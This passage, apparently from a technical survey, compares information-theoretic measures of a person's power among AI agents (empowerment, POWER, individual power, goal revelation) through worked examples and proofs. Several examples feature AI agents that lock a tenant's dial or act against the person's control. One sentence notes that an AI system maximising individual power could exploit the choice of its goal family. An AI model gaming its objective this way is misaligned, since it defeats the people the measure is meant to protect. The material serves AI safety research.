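$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid S_0=s).$$

Empowerment was designed for artificial agents, not people. In their introduction *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani present it as a universal motivation that doesn't depend on any task. An agent with nothing particular to do can move to wherever its empowerment is highest. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani stress in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025) that the agent never carries out the "probing" actions in the formula, which serve only to calculate what it could do. The same is true when the formula is applied to a person, so its probability distribution over actions doesn't imply that the person acts at random.

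In a deterministic world, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(S'\mid A)=0$ and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of distinct outcomes the person can reach. For example, a passenger in a lift that has sixteen buttons but stops at only two floors has 1 bit of empowerment.

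Noise lowers empowerment, sometimes substantially, because different actions start to produce the same outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reports an average empowerment of 0.585 bits across 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes. Perfect control over the five outcomes would give 2.32 bits.

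Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as distinct. Most versions of the calculation cover only what the agent can sense, and the choice of sensor plays much of the role that the goal family plays in POWER. When the panel's outcomes form pairs that differ only by colour, as before, the person has 2 bits of empowerment with a sensor that registers colour and 1 bit with a colour-blind one. Empowerment therefore still depends on a choice about which outcomes matter, but that choice is made in the description of the state, where it is easier to overlook.

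### The four buttons, with the working for case 2

On the panel of four buttons, the deterministic cases only need counting.

| | What the person can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Case 0 | any of the four outcomes | 2 bits |
| Case 1 | outcome 1 or outcome 2 | 1 bit |
| Case 2 | outcome 1, or an even gamble between outcomes 1 and 2 | 0.32 bits |
| Case 3 | any of the four outcomes | 2 bits |

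In case 2, let $p$ be the probability of pressing button 2 or 4, the gamble. Outcome 2 then occurs with probability $p/2$. Write $h(x)$ for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The outcome's entropy is $h(p/2)$. Knowing the button leaves no uncertainty after button 1 or 3 and a full bit after button 2 or 4, which is $p$ bits on average. The mutual information is therefore

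$$I = h(p/2)-p.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-p/2)/(p/2)=4$, so $p=2/5$ and outcome 2 occurs one time in five. The capacity is $h(1/5)-2/5 = 0.722-0.4 = 0.322$ bits, or exactly $\log_2 1.25$. The best distribution uses the gamble less than half the time because its outcome is noisy. Empowerment falls by 84% from case 0 to case 2, while option value falls by 72%.

Most channels have no such neat solution. The standard method for a finite number of actions and outcomes is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeats two steps. It starts with some distribution over actions and works out, for each outcome $s'$, the probability $q(a\mid s')$ that action $a$ produced it. It then gives each action a new probability proportional to

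$$2^{\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\log_2 q(a\mid s')},$$

which is large for actions that an observer could identify from their outcomes. In case 2, start with even odds between the safe buttons and the gamble. Outcome 1 then comes from the safe choice with probability 2/3 and from the gamble with probability 1/3, while outcome 2 can come only from the gamble. The new weights are 2/3 for the safe choice and $\sqrt{1/3}\approx 0.577$ for the gamble, so the probability of the gamble drops from 0.5 to 0.464. Further rounds give 0.441 and 0.426, and it settles at 0.4. The weights then add up to 1.25, whose logarithm is the capacity.

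The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Ten presses on a four-button panel allow over a million sequences, so researchers have to approximate a person's empowerment in realistic settings.

Empowerment misses case 3 because mutual information doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labeled or on the person's false belief about the labels. After the rewiring, each button still has its own outcome, so an observer who knew the wiring could still work out the button from the outcome. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out in 2022 that randomly permuting the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change the one-step information from the user's commands to the next state. POWER also misses case 3, but because it assumes the best policy. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear meaning in terms of attaining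 goals and makes no allowance for bounded rationality. A later formal proof supports their first objection by showing that one interface can have a higher capacity than another while blocking every goal the person might hold.

### Responding to what happens

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. This "open-loop" version can badly understate what a person can do, because people choose each action after seeing what has happened so far.

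Suppose two buttons produce two different outcomes. Each morning an AI agent tosses a coin to decide whether to swap which button produces which outcome, and a lamp shows whether they are swapped. If a person must choose a button the night before, either button leads to either outcome with even odds, so the outcome carries 0 bits of information about which button they pressed. A person who sees the lamp first can choose either outcome. If the agent removed the lamp, it would still treat the buttons the same way, but the person would lose all control over the outcome.

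Tiomkin and colleagues built a less artificial case, the Windy Bridge. A robot on a grid can cross a three-step bridge, with water on both sides, to reach a large open area. With some probability, a gust moves it to a random neighbouring square, and a robot that lands in the water can no longer act. Empowerment calculated over fixed action sequences dips towards the middle of the bridge, because many sequences end in the water, so a robot that moves towards higher empowerment stays on the near side. If the calculation includes course corrections, empowerment rises steadily along the bridge. The two values are equal when there is no wind. As the wind gets stronger, both fall and the gap between them widens.

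Feedback can also make mutual information overstate a person's control. Mutual information measures correlation, and as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains, feedback increases correlation without any extra information flowing from input to output. Suppose a signal turns red or green at random every hour, and a person always presses the button matching the last colour. The sequence of presses and the sequence of colours share about 1 bit of mutual information per hour, even though the presses don't affect the signal.

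Directed information counts only the flow from actions to later states:

$$I(A\to S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\;S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far add about the next state, beyond what all the earlier states already provide. For the person who copies the signal, every term is zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recalls that directed information equals mutual information when influence flows one way only. It also recalls a conservation law, under which the mutual information between the two sequences is the sum of a forward flow and a backward flow. In the example, all the mutual information flows backward, from the signal to the person.

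Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum of this quantity over all the ways a person could act in response to what they have seen. Their version covers the whole course of events, not only the final state, so it is never smaller than the 2005 version over the same horizon. Analysts comparing published figures should check that the figures use the same version.

Tiomkin and colleagues' "process empowerment" also allows feedback, but it is a different quantity, the maximum information that the actions *and the observed intermediate states* carry about the final state. Suppose an agent picks one of two gas suppliers at random in the morning and keeps to it all day. The tenant sees the choice at noon but has no say in it. The noon observation fully predicts the evening state, so the tenant's process empowerment is 1 bit, while the directed information from the tenant's actions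 is 0. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula includes the effect of what the agent observes. They kept it because they could extend the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to it and had no equally convenient algorithm for a version that counts only actions. This may matter little for a robot on a windy bridge, but it is a serious flaw when measuring the power of people among AI agents, because they would be counted as controlling anything they can watch happening.

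### The same dial beside different agents

Once the AI agents' policies are fixed, the analyst averages over the agents' actions to get the person's channel, using the formula for $P_\pi(s'\mid s,a_h)$ from the example of the flat with the boiler agent and the buying agent. The tenant's empowerment is the capacity of this channel. Suppose that turning the dial down always leaves the room cold, while the effect of turning it up depends on both agents, as before.

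| Boiler agent obeys | Gas is in stock | Chance that "up" warms the room | Tenant's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 1 | 1 bit |
| 80% of the time | always | 0.8 | 0.62 bits |
| always | half the time | 0.5 | 0.32 bits |
| 80% of the time | half the time | 0.4 | 0.25 bits |

The tenant and the dial are the same in every row. A person's empowerment therefore depends on the agents around them, and an analyst can't apply a figure calculated for one set of agents to another.

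For some agents, empowerment gives figures that few people would accept as a measure of the tenant's power. A boiler agent that always did the opposite of the dial setting would leave the tenant a full bit of empowerment, more than the agent that obeys 80% of the time. This makes sense only if the tenant has noticed the reversal. An agent that kept the room warm at every dial setting would leave the tenant 0 bits, even if the tenant had always wanted a warm room. That result is defensible, since the tenant couldn't get a cold room if they ever wanted one, but it means that empowerment can fall while service improves.

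Like POWER in games, empowerment computed this way requires the analyst to know the agents' policies, and it doesn't distinguish forced from voluntary obedience.

### Agents that interfere with one another

In the flat, only the tenant's actions counted as a signal. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) treats two agents equally, as senders whose signals interfere in a shared environment, which is called a multiple-access channel. The analysis covers a single step from a fixed starting state, and both agents see the whole resulting state $R$.

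If the agents choose their actions $A$ and $B$ independently, the pairs of rates at which they can get information into the environment have to satisfy

$$R_A\le I(A;R\mid B),\qquad R_B\le I(B;R\mid A),\qquad R_A+R_B\le I(A,B;R).$$

In a simple example, a tenant and an AI agent each have one of the two switches for a staircase light, which changes if exactly one of them flips a switch. Each could control the light completely, at a rate of 1 bit, if the other left its switch alone. But the light has only two states, so their rates can't add up to more than 1 bit. Capdepuy and colleagues note that usually only one agent can send at its full rate, and doing so restricts the other.

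The first two limits assume that the other agent's action is known when each agent's contribution is calculated. But the tenant at the bottom of the stairs can't see what the agent at the top is doing at the same moment. If the agent flips its switch with probability 1/2, the formula $I(A;R\mid B)$ still gives the tenant a limit of 1 bit, but the tenant's actual influence on whether the light changes, $I(A;R)$, is 0. Capdepuy and colleagues therefore also calculate the limits when the agents know only some shared information.

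Coordination between agents can increase the channel's capacity. Suppose two buying agents can each order one crate or none, and the state records the total. If they decide independently, the total can carry at most 1.5 bits. If they follow a shared plan that makes totals of 0, 1 and 2 crates equally likely, it carries $\log_2 3\approx 1.585$ bits. The gain of 0.085 bits is slightly more than the 0.082 bits of information that the two orders share under the plan. Capdepuy and colleagues found channels with this property in a numerical search over a grid of about 1.5 million channels, each with two actions per agent and four outcomes. Coordination never more than doubled the capacity in that search, but they have not proved that this limit always holds.

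The gain from coordination disappears if the analyst discounts whatever the shared plan already contained. Coordinated agents have no more independent influence than uncoordinated ones, but together they can steer the environment more precisely. An analyst who measured each AI agent alone and added up the results would miss this added precision. The joint capacity is not evidence that anyone has lost anything, because it is the same whether the shopkeeper wanted the extra crates or can't get rid of them.

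Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the idea to many agents that move continuously. Each agent has its own receiver, its own future state, and the actions of all the others reach that receiver as noise. In one dimension, their measure reduces to

$$\mathfrak{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{sensor noise}+\text{interference}}\Big).$$

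An agent whose signal is three times as strong as the sensor noise has 1 bit of empowerment. If a neighbour adds interference twice as strong as the sensor noise, the agent's empowerment drops to half a bit. Shah and colleagues find the interference by letting each agent in turn choose the hypothetical actions that maximise its own empowerment, given the other agents' choices. They repeat this until no agent can improve, which is a Nash equilibrium.

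In the smallest experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each agent turns its own hinge and tries to raise its empowerment over its own angle. When one agent is much stronger, it tends to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon holds the weaker one down. When they are about equally strong, both can stand upright, although each then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent does. If the right-hand agent works to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left one gets upright in many cases where it would otherwise be too weak.

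In the larger experiments, agents fly in a flock and each controls its own heading. When they follow the usual rule of aligning with their neighbours, average empowerment falls steadily as they all end up flying the same way. When 125 agents each maximise their own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams flying in opposite directions, and average empowerment stays much higher. When 99 agents work for a single leader, the leader gains empowerment and flies against the others, which align and lose their own freedom of direction.

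These are simulations of simple physics, and the equilibrium is a questionable model of AI agents at work. It makes every agent's hypothetical actions as informative as possible for that agent, which makes them hard for others to predict. Real agents mostly do predictable things, and people can work around them. In the staircase light example, the tenant's empowerment depends on how predictable the AI agent is. If the agent flips its switch at random, the tenant's empowerment is 0 bits however they use their own switch, and there is an equilibrium in which both have 0 bits. In another equilibrium, the agent leaves its switch alone and the tenant has 1 bit. An analyst who reports an equilibrium value for this game therefore has to say which equilibrium it comes from.

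### Coupled and transfer empowerment

Shah and colleagues model other agents' effect on a person only as interference, and leave measuring influence over others to future work. They contrast their approach with that of Jaques and colleagues, who in 2019 rewarded learning agents for causally affecting one another's actions, whether or not the effect helped anyone.

Transfer empowerment applies the original definition to influence of this kind. It is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another's later states. From an AI agent $r$ to a person $h$, it is

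$$\mathfrak{E}_{r\to h}(s)=\max_{p(a_r)} I(A_r;\,S'_h\mid s),$$

and swapping $r$ and $h$ gives the transfer in the other direction. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton used a term of this kind in 2016 to design companion characters for computer games. Their method, coupled empowerment maximisation, combines the companion's empowerment and the player's with a transfer capacity between the two, in the summary by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. The player's term gives the companion a reason to keep the player's options open, and the companion's own term gives it a reason to stay able to act. Neither of these requires the two to have anything to do with each other, which is the gap the transfer term fills. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, also combined three empowerment terms, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high.

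The transfer from a person to an agent falls when the person loses control over the agent, but the transfer from the agent to the person may not, because it measures what the agent could do to the person. Suppose the boiler agent can either fire the boiler or not, and at first it follows the tenant's dial setting. The tenant's own empowerment over the room and the transfer from the tenant to the agent are both 1 bit. When the agent locks the dial, both drop to 0. The transfer from the agent to the tenant stays at 1 bit, because the agent could make the room warm or cold both before and after the lock.

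Neither figure distinguishes help from harm. An agent that can rescue a player and an agent that can trap one may have the same transfer empowerment, and an agent that does the reverse of every order scores as highly as one that obeys. The designer must also choose how to combine the terms. If the designer simply adds them, a companion can offset the loss of one bit of the player's empowerment by gaining one bit of its own.

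With three or more parties, an analyst who measures only transfers between pairs can also miss influence that a group holds jointly. Suppose two AI agents each control one of the two switches for the tenant's staircase light, and each flips its switch with probability 1/2. The transfer from either agent to the tenant is 0 bits when the analyst averages over the other agent's random flips, even though the two agents together control the light completely.

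## Power as the chance of attaining one's goals, and why the measures disagree

POWER and empowerment both show no loss for the person at the rewired panel in case 3, even though that person never gets the outcome they press for. In August 2026 Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure that captures this loss. It combines, over a whole goal family, the chances that a person would attain each goal if they pursued it the way people actually behave.

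### From one goal to individual power

A goal $g$ is again a set of states. For each goal in the family, the analyst supplies a model of how the person would behave while pursuing it. The AI agents' policies stay the same whatever the goal is, since the agents don't know it. The person's capability for $g$ in state $s$ is then

$$C_h(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } g \text{ and the game is over},\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

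where $\gamma_h$ is the person's discount factor and the average runs over the possible next states.

Suppose the tenant whose dial warms the room with probability 0.4 can try once an hour, the tries are independent, and the tenant goes out in three hours. With $\gamma_h=0.9$ and one try left, the tenant's capability for a warm room is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. With two tries left it is 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.36), or about 0.55, and with three it is about 0.66. Without discounting, the capability with three tries left would be the chance that at least one works, about 0.78.

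The model also averages over all the goals other people might have, so a tenant's capability for parking outside the house depends on how often the neighbours would want the space.

A goal counts as attained as soon as the person first reaches it. "Warm at some point today" is therefore a goal, but "warm all day" is one only if the state includes a record of the day so far. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend capability to goals like "warm all day" by counting them as attained as soon as nothing that happens later could spoil them.

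Individual power combines the capabilities into one figure:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The sum is roughly the number of goals the person can attain, and the logarithm converts it to bits. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) reduces the weight of unreliable goals. With $\zeta=2$, a goal the person would attain half the time counts for a quarter as much as one they would always attain.

### How far the axioms determine the formula

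Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from axioms, which are conditions they think any reasonable measure should meet. The axioms for capability let it depend only on how probable the possible courses of events are. It must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, 1 when the person has attained it, and less than 1 otherwise, because a goal can become irrelevant while the person waits. Until the goal is attained, capability must follow from the chances at the next step and rise when those chances improve. Many formulas meet these conditions. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest, a discounted probability, and call the choice pragmatic.

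The axioms for individual power are more restrictive. The first four imply that each goal makes its own separate contribution to a sum:

- The figure depends only on how high the capabilities are, and not on which goals they belong to. This is neutrality.
- The figure rises continuously when any capability rises.
- If a goal has the same capability in two situations, it can't affect which of them gives more power.
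- Adding an unattainable goal to the family changes nothing.

A fifth axiom, the preference for reliability, is that moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. If everything takes a day longer, all capabilities shrink by the same factor, and the sixth axiom requires that this not change which of two situations gives more power. Together, these two axioms allow only functions that raise capability to an exponent $\zeta$ above 1.

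The logarithm comes from the last axiom, under which power over unconnected matters adds up. Suppose a person can choose with certainty among four radio stations and, independently, among eight dial settings. There are 32 combined goals, such as "station 2 and setting 5". The sum for the combined goals is the product of the two separate sums, 4 × 8 = 32. The logarithm turns that product into an addition, so the person has 2 + 3 = 5 bits of power.

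No axiom fixes the value of $\zeta$, but Heitzig and Potham argue for 2. If one of $k$ outcomes occurs at random whatever the person does, individual power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. They suggest that this complete lack of control should have the negative of the value for complete control, $\log_2 k$, which requires $\zeta=2$. They add that this choice simplifies some related formulas in information theory. These arguments rest on symmetry and convenience, not on evidence of how much reliability matters to people. The symmetry also depends on leaving the person's present state out of the goal family. The main definition requires every state to belong to some goal, so under it individual power is never negative.

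### Reliable goals and vital goals

Preferring reliability seems right because it's hard to make plans that depend on a coin toss. For example, one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own. The second person therefore has a capability of 1/2 for each of four outcomes. With $\zeta=1$, both people have 1 bit of power. With $\zeta=2$, the first counts as more powerful, because they still have 1 bit and the second has 0.

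But the axiom covers much more than this comparison. Suppose a shopkeeper might want any of ten products, and the AI agent that handles the orders can get each of them 60% of the time. A new agent can get five standard products every time, but the other five only 20% of the time. The average success rate is still 60%, but the sum of squared capabilities rises from 3.6 to 5.2, so the shopkeeper's individual power rises from 1.85 to 2.38 bits. A shopkeeper who plans to sell something unusual would not consider this a gain. AI agents could plausibly cause this kind of shift, since routine requests are the easiest to automate.

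Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set $\zeta$ above 1 in an earlier version of the measure, to give an AI agent an incentive to reduce uncertainty. That may be a good reason when the measure serves as an objective for an AI system, but an analyst who only wants to measure power can use $\zeta=1$, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow. The shopkeeper then has 2.58 bits with either agent, so the measure no longer shows a gain, but it doesn't show the loss of the unusual products either.

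Neutrality between goals causes a similar problem. Suppose a tenant can choose any of eight shades of grey for the hallway and can make the bedroom warm or cold. If these are ten separate goals, each certain to be attained if chosen, the tenant's individual power is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. An AI agent then turns the heating off for good and makes a ninth shade available. Ten goals are still attainable, so the tenant's individual power is unchanged. The analyst could make it fall by listing 19, 20 and 21 degrees as separate goals, but counting warmth three times gives a sensible answer here only by coincidence.

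Weighting goals neutrally fits Heitzig and Potham's decision not to rely on people's actual goals, because any other weighting would have to come from somebody's judgement of what matters. But they concede that the choice of goals can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals have many more variants than others and some are much broader. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI system maximising individual power could exploit the choice of its goal family.

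One proposed remedy is to treat every possible state as a goal instead of listing goals separately. The measure then depends on how the modeller describes the states, which is also a problem for empowerment. Heitzig and Potham had rejected single-state goals in 2025 as too specific for complex environments, and had warned that a family of such goals would behave badly when the modeller added detail. The other remedy is to weight goals by how likely the person is to hold them, but this gives up neutrality and requires knowledge of the person's goals, which the measure was designed to avoid needing.

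POWER involves the same choice. The usual calculation draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, so it treats shades of grey paint and heating alike. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 form the maximum-entropy distribution, which builds in the least information about what is valuable. That is a reasonable default for an unknown agent, but the analyst usually knows that heating matters more to a tenant than paint.

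### The four buttons by all three measures

For the panel of four buttons, we set $\zeta=2$, apply no discounting, and count the four outcomes, but not the starting state, as goals. The person trusts the labels and presses the button for the outcome they want.

In case 0 this always works, so individual power is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In case 1 it always works for outcomes 1 and 2 and never for the others, which gives 1 bit. In case 2 the person can always get outcome 1 and gets outcome 2 half the time when they try for it, which gives $\log_2(1+\tfrac14)$, or 0.32 bits. In case 3 it never works, so the sum is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Once the person learns the new wiring, they can get any outcome again, and their power returns to 2 bits.

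| | POWER | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 0 | 0.80 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Case 1 | 0.67 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Case 2 | 0.58 | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Case 3, person trusts the labels | 0.80 | 2 bits | −∞ |
| Case 3, person has learned the wiring | 0.80 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Same outcome whatever the button | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random outcome whatever the button | 0.50 | 0 bits | −2 bits |

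Empowerment and individual power match in case 2 only by coincidence. They differ if $\zeta=1$, which makes individual power 0.58 bits, and they also differ at other odds. In the flat, where turning the dial down always leaves the room cold, a dial that warms the room 80% of the time gives the tenant 0.62 bits of empowerment and 0.71 bits of individual power. At 40%, the figures are 0.25 and 0.21.

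The minus infinity in case 3 arises only because the starting state is not counted as a goal already attained. Heitzig and Potham's main definition does count it, which adds 1 to every sum and changes the first four rows to 2.32, 1.58, 1.17 and 0 bits. Their derivation of the formula needs this extra goal, but they drop it when they compare individual power with empowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop it too. Analysts who compare published figures therefore need to check whether each one includes the starting state.

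In the last two rows of the table, the buttons have no effect. POWER and empowerment don't distinguish between them, but individual power is 2 bits higher when the outcome is fixed, because someone who wants that outcome is certain to get it. Individual power therefore reflects reliable provision as well as control. By this measure, a boiler agent that ignores the dial and always heats the room gives the tenant more power than one that ignores the dial and heats the room at random.

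The three measures can rank situations differently even when the person understands everything. Suppose one AI assistant can fetch either of two books and never makes a mistake. Another can fetch any of eight books, but it brings the right one only 60% of the time and otherwise brings one of the other seven at random.

| | POWER | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two books, always right | 0.67 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
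| Eight books, right 60% of the time | 0.71 | 0.91 bits | 1.53 bits |

The reader has more empowerment with the first assistant but more POWER and more individual power with the second. Wrong books lower empowerment because they make it harder to work out from the delivery which book the reader asked for. Individual power depends only on how often the right book arrives. Choosing between the assistants requires knowing what the reader needs them for, which none of the three figures includes.

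Heitzig and Potham proved that in a one-step choice, individual power is never lower than empowerment if $\zeta=1$, each goal is a single outcome, and the person always picks the best action. This relation can fail when people make mistakes or have false beliefs, as in case 3.

### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a further quantity, goal revelation. Suppose the person's goal $G$ is equally likely to be any of $N$ goals. An onlooker knows how the person would pursue each goal and how the AI agents behave, and watches the sequence of states $\xi$ that follows. Goal revelation is the amount the onlooker learns about the goal, in bits:

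$$\mathbb{I}(G;\xi\mid s)=H(G\mid s)-H(G\mid \xi,s).$$

It can't exceed $\log_2 N$, the onlooker's initial uncertainty. If the person would behave the same way whatever their goal, it is zero.

Their main theorem puts goal revelation between a floor $B$, which they calculate from individual power, and empowerment:

$$B\;\le\;\text{goal revelation}\;\le\;\text{directed information}\;\le\;\text{empowerment}.$$

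The directed information here flows from the person's actions to the states when the person behaves as modelled. It can't exceed empowerment, which is its maximum over all the ways the person could act. Revelation can't exceed the directed information, because the goal affects events only through the person's actions. This assumes that the AI agents don't respond to the goal in any other way.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. The onlooker sees which goal came about and guesses that the person was pursuing it. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and the average success rate is at least $2^{I_h}/N$. The onlooker's error rate is therefore at most $e=1-2^{I_h}/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone with a low error rate can still be. It gives

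$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. If $e$ is no better than random guessing, $B$ is 0. The argument requires that no two goals can come about together and that none of them holds at the start.

Applied to the four buttons, the theorem gives the following figures in bits.

| | Floor $B$ | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
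| Case 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Case 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Case 3, person trusts the labels | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In case 2, revelation is slightly lower than empowerment because a person with four equally likely goals presses a gamble button half the time, while the distribution that achieves the capacity gives those buttons a total probability of only 40%. The floor is tight when the person can attain everything, but becomes very loose as soon as they can't.

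The theorem compares empowerment with the floor, not with individual power itself. Individual power can exceed empowerment, as it does with the assistant that fetches eight books. When individual power is at least zero, the floor rises with it, so an AI agent that raises individual power also raises the guaranteed minimum of revelation, though revelation itself may still fall.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted the text and did the derivations, while one of them directed the work and revised the prose. They used other instances of Claude, and Google's Gemini, to look for errors. The main steps of the proof are standard inequalities, and a reader can check the small examples by hand.

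### High empowerment with every goal out of reach

High individual power guarantees some revelation, and empowerment is at least as great as revelation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that neither inference holds in reverse. Their first counterexample is a toggle board.

A person stands in a hub with a board of seven switches and doors to four rooms. They have three steps, and their goal is to enter a particular room. At each step they can try a door, flip one switch or wait. An AI agent can either lock the doors and leave the switches working, or freeze the switches and open the doors.

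With the switches live, the person has eight distinguishable moves at each step, the seven flips and doing nothing. Over three steps, that makes $8^3=512$ different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or wait throughout, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

| | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each room |
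|---|---|---|---|
| Switches live, doors locked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Switches frozen, doors open | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An AI agent that maximised the person's empowerment would lock the doors. With ten steps, the person's empowerment is 30 bits with the doors locked and 5.36 bits with them unlocked, and the difference grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, but the 2005 definition of empowerment, which counts only final states, gives the same ranking. By the 2005 definition, three flips can produce 64 patterns on the board, or 6 bits. With the doors open, the person can end up in any of five places, or 2.32 bits.

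The counterexample is a convincing objection to computing empowerment from a detailed description of the world without specifying people's goals. It is a weaker argument for individual power, because the result depends largely on choosing a goal family that includes the four rooms and leaves out the switches. If the analyst treated every possible state as a goal, without discounting, the person would have 6 bits of individual power with the doors locked and 2.32 bits with them open. An analyst who left the switches out of the state would find no empowerment with the doors locked. All the measures go wrong if they include the switches, so somebody has to know that the switches don't matter. The advantage of individual power is that the analyst has to make this explicit in a list of goals.

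### High revelation with no success

The second counterexample is a scrambled interface for two goals. When the interface works properly, it gives the person the outcome they are pursuing 90% of the time. In the other 10%, it fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. An onlooker therefore learns the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

If the two outcomes are swapped, someone pursuing either goal gets the other one 90% of the time. An onlooker who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. With $\zeta=1$, the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that any quantity that stays the same when the goals exchange labels cannot be used to guarantee that people attain their goals. Case 3 is the same example with four goals and no failures.

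Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already run into this problem when designing real interfaces. In *First Contact*, they wanted to train interfaces for people who, for example, control a robot arm with their eyes, without asking the users what they were trying to do. They pointed out that maximising the information that flows from the user's commands to the next state wouldn't be enough, because a keyboard with scrambled keys scores as well as an ordinary one, although hardly anyone could type on it.

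Their remedy is to add the information that flows the other way, from the state to the user's commands. They assume that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, because they get confused or try one key after another. The sum of the two flows is the mutual information between a command $x_t$ and the change of state around it:

$$\mathbb{I}(s_t;x_t)+\mathbb{I}(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\mathbb{I}\big(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})\big).$$

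Reddy and colleagues tested this score on 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games. The score had a moderate average rank correlation with task success, 0.43, but in each of the five domains the interface with the highest score was also the most successful. In a further study, twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse whose movements had been altered. After less than 30 minutes, an interface trained on the score alone let them reach their targets faster than a random one did.

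The remedy depends on people becoming confused. Someone in case 3 who keeps trusting the labels gives consistent commands, so the score stays high even though the person fails every time. Capability doesn't have this weakness, but a designer can't compute it without a goal family and a model of the person. Reddy and colleagues' score needs only a record of states and commands, so a designer can compute it without knowing what users want.

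### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the scrambled interface are extreme cases built to break the measures. To see how the quantities behave in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. These are the random one-step situations mentioned earlier, with eight actions and five outcomes, and the outcomes are also the goals. The simulation draws each action's outcome probabilities at random, with every set equally likely. The person knows these probabilities and takes the action with the best chance of success. There is no discounting, and $\zeta$ is 1.

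The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states, as it must if the theorem is correct. Goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits, compared with 0.585 bits for empowerment. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits.

The onlooker starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, and most of it remains. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate two causes. Different behaviour can lead to the same outcome, which accounts for 1.687 bits on average, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour, which accounts for 0.138 bits. The second cause appeared in a third of the states, where one action was best for more than one goal. It could matter far more in other settings. If a hundred goals produce only two distinguishable behaviours, for example, an onlooker can never learn more than 1 bit about the goal.

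Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare rankings. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs of states that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% of environments |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% of environments |
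| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | not reported |

The floor puts these states in the same order as individual power does. A correlation of 0.581 therefore means that empowerment and individual power agree on the order of about 79% of pairs of states. Agreement was lower in environments with more actions and outcomes, and higher when each action's result was more predictable.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates how well the measures agree on the best state, since two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, the margin was usually small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation was on average at the 98th for empowerment. In such environments, an analyst who used one measure in place of another would usually pick a good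 state, though often not the best one.

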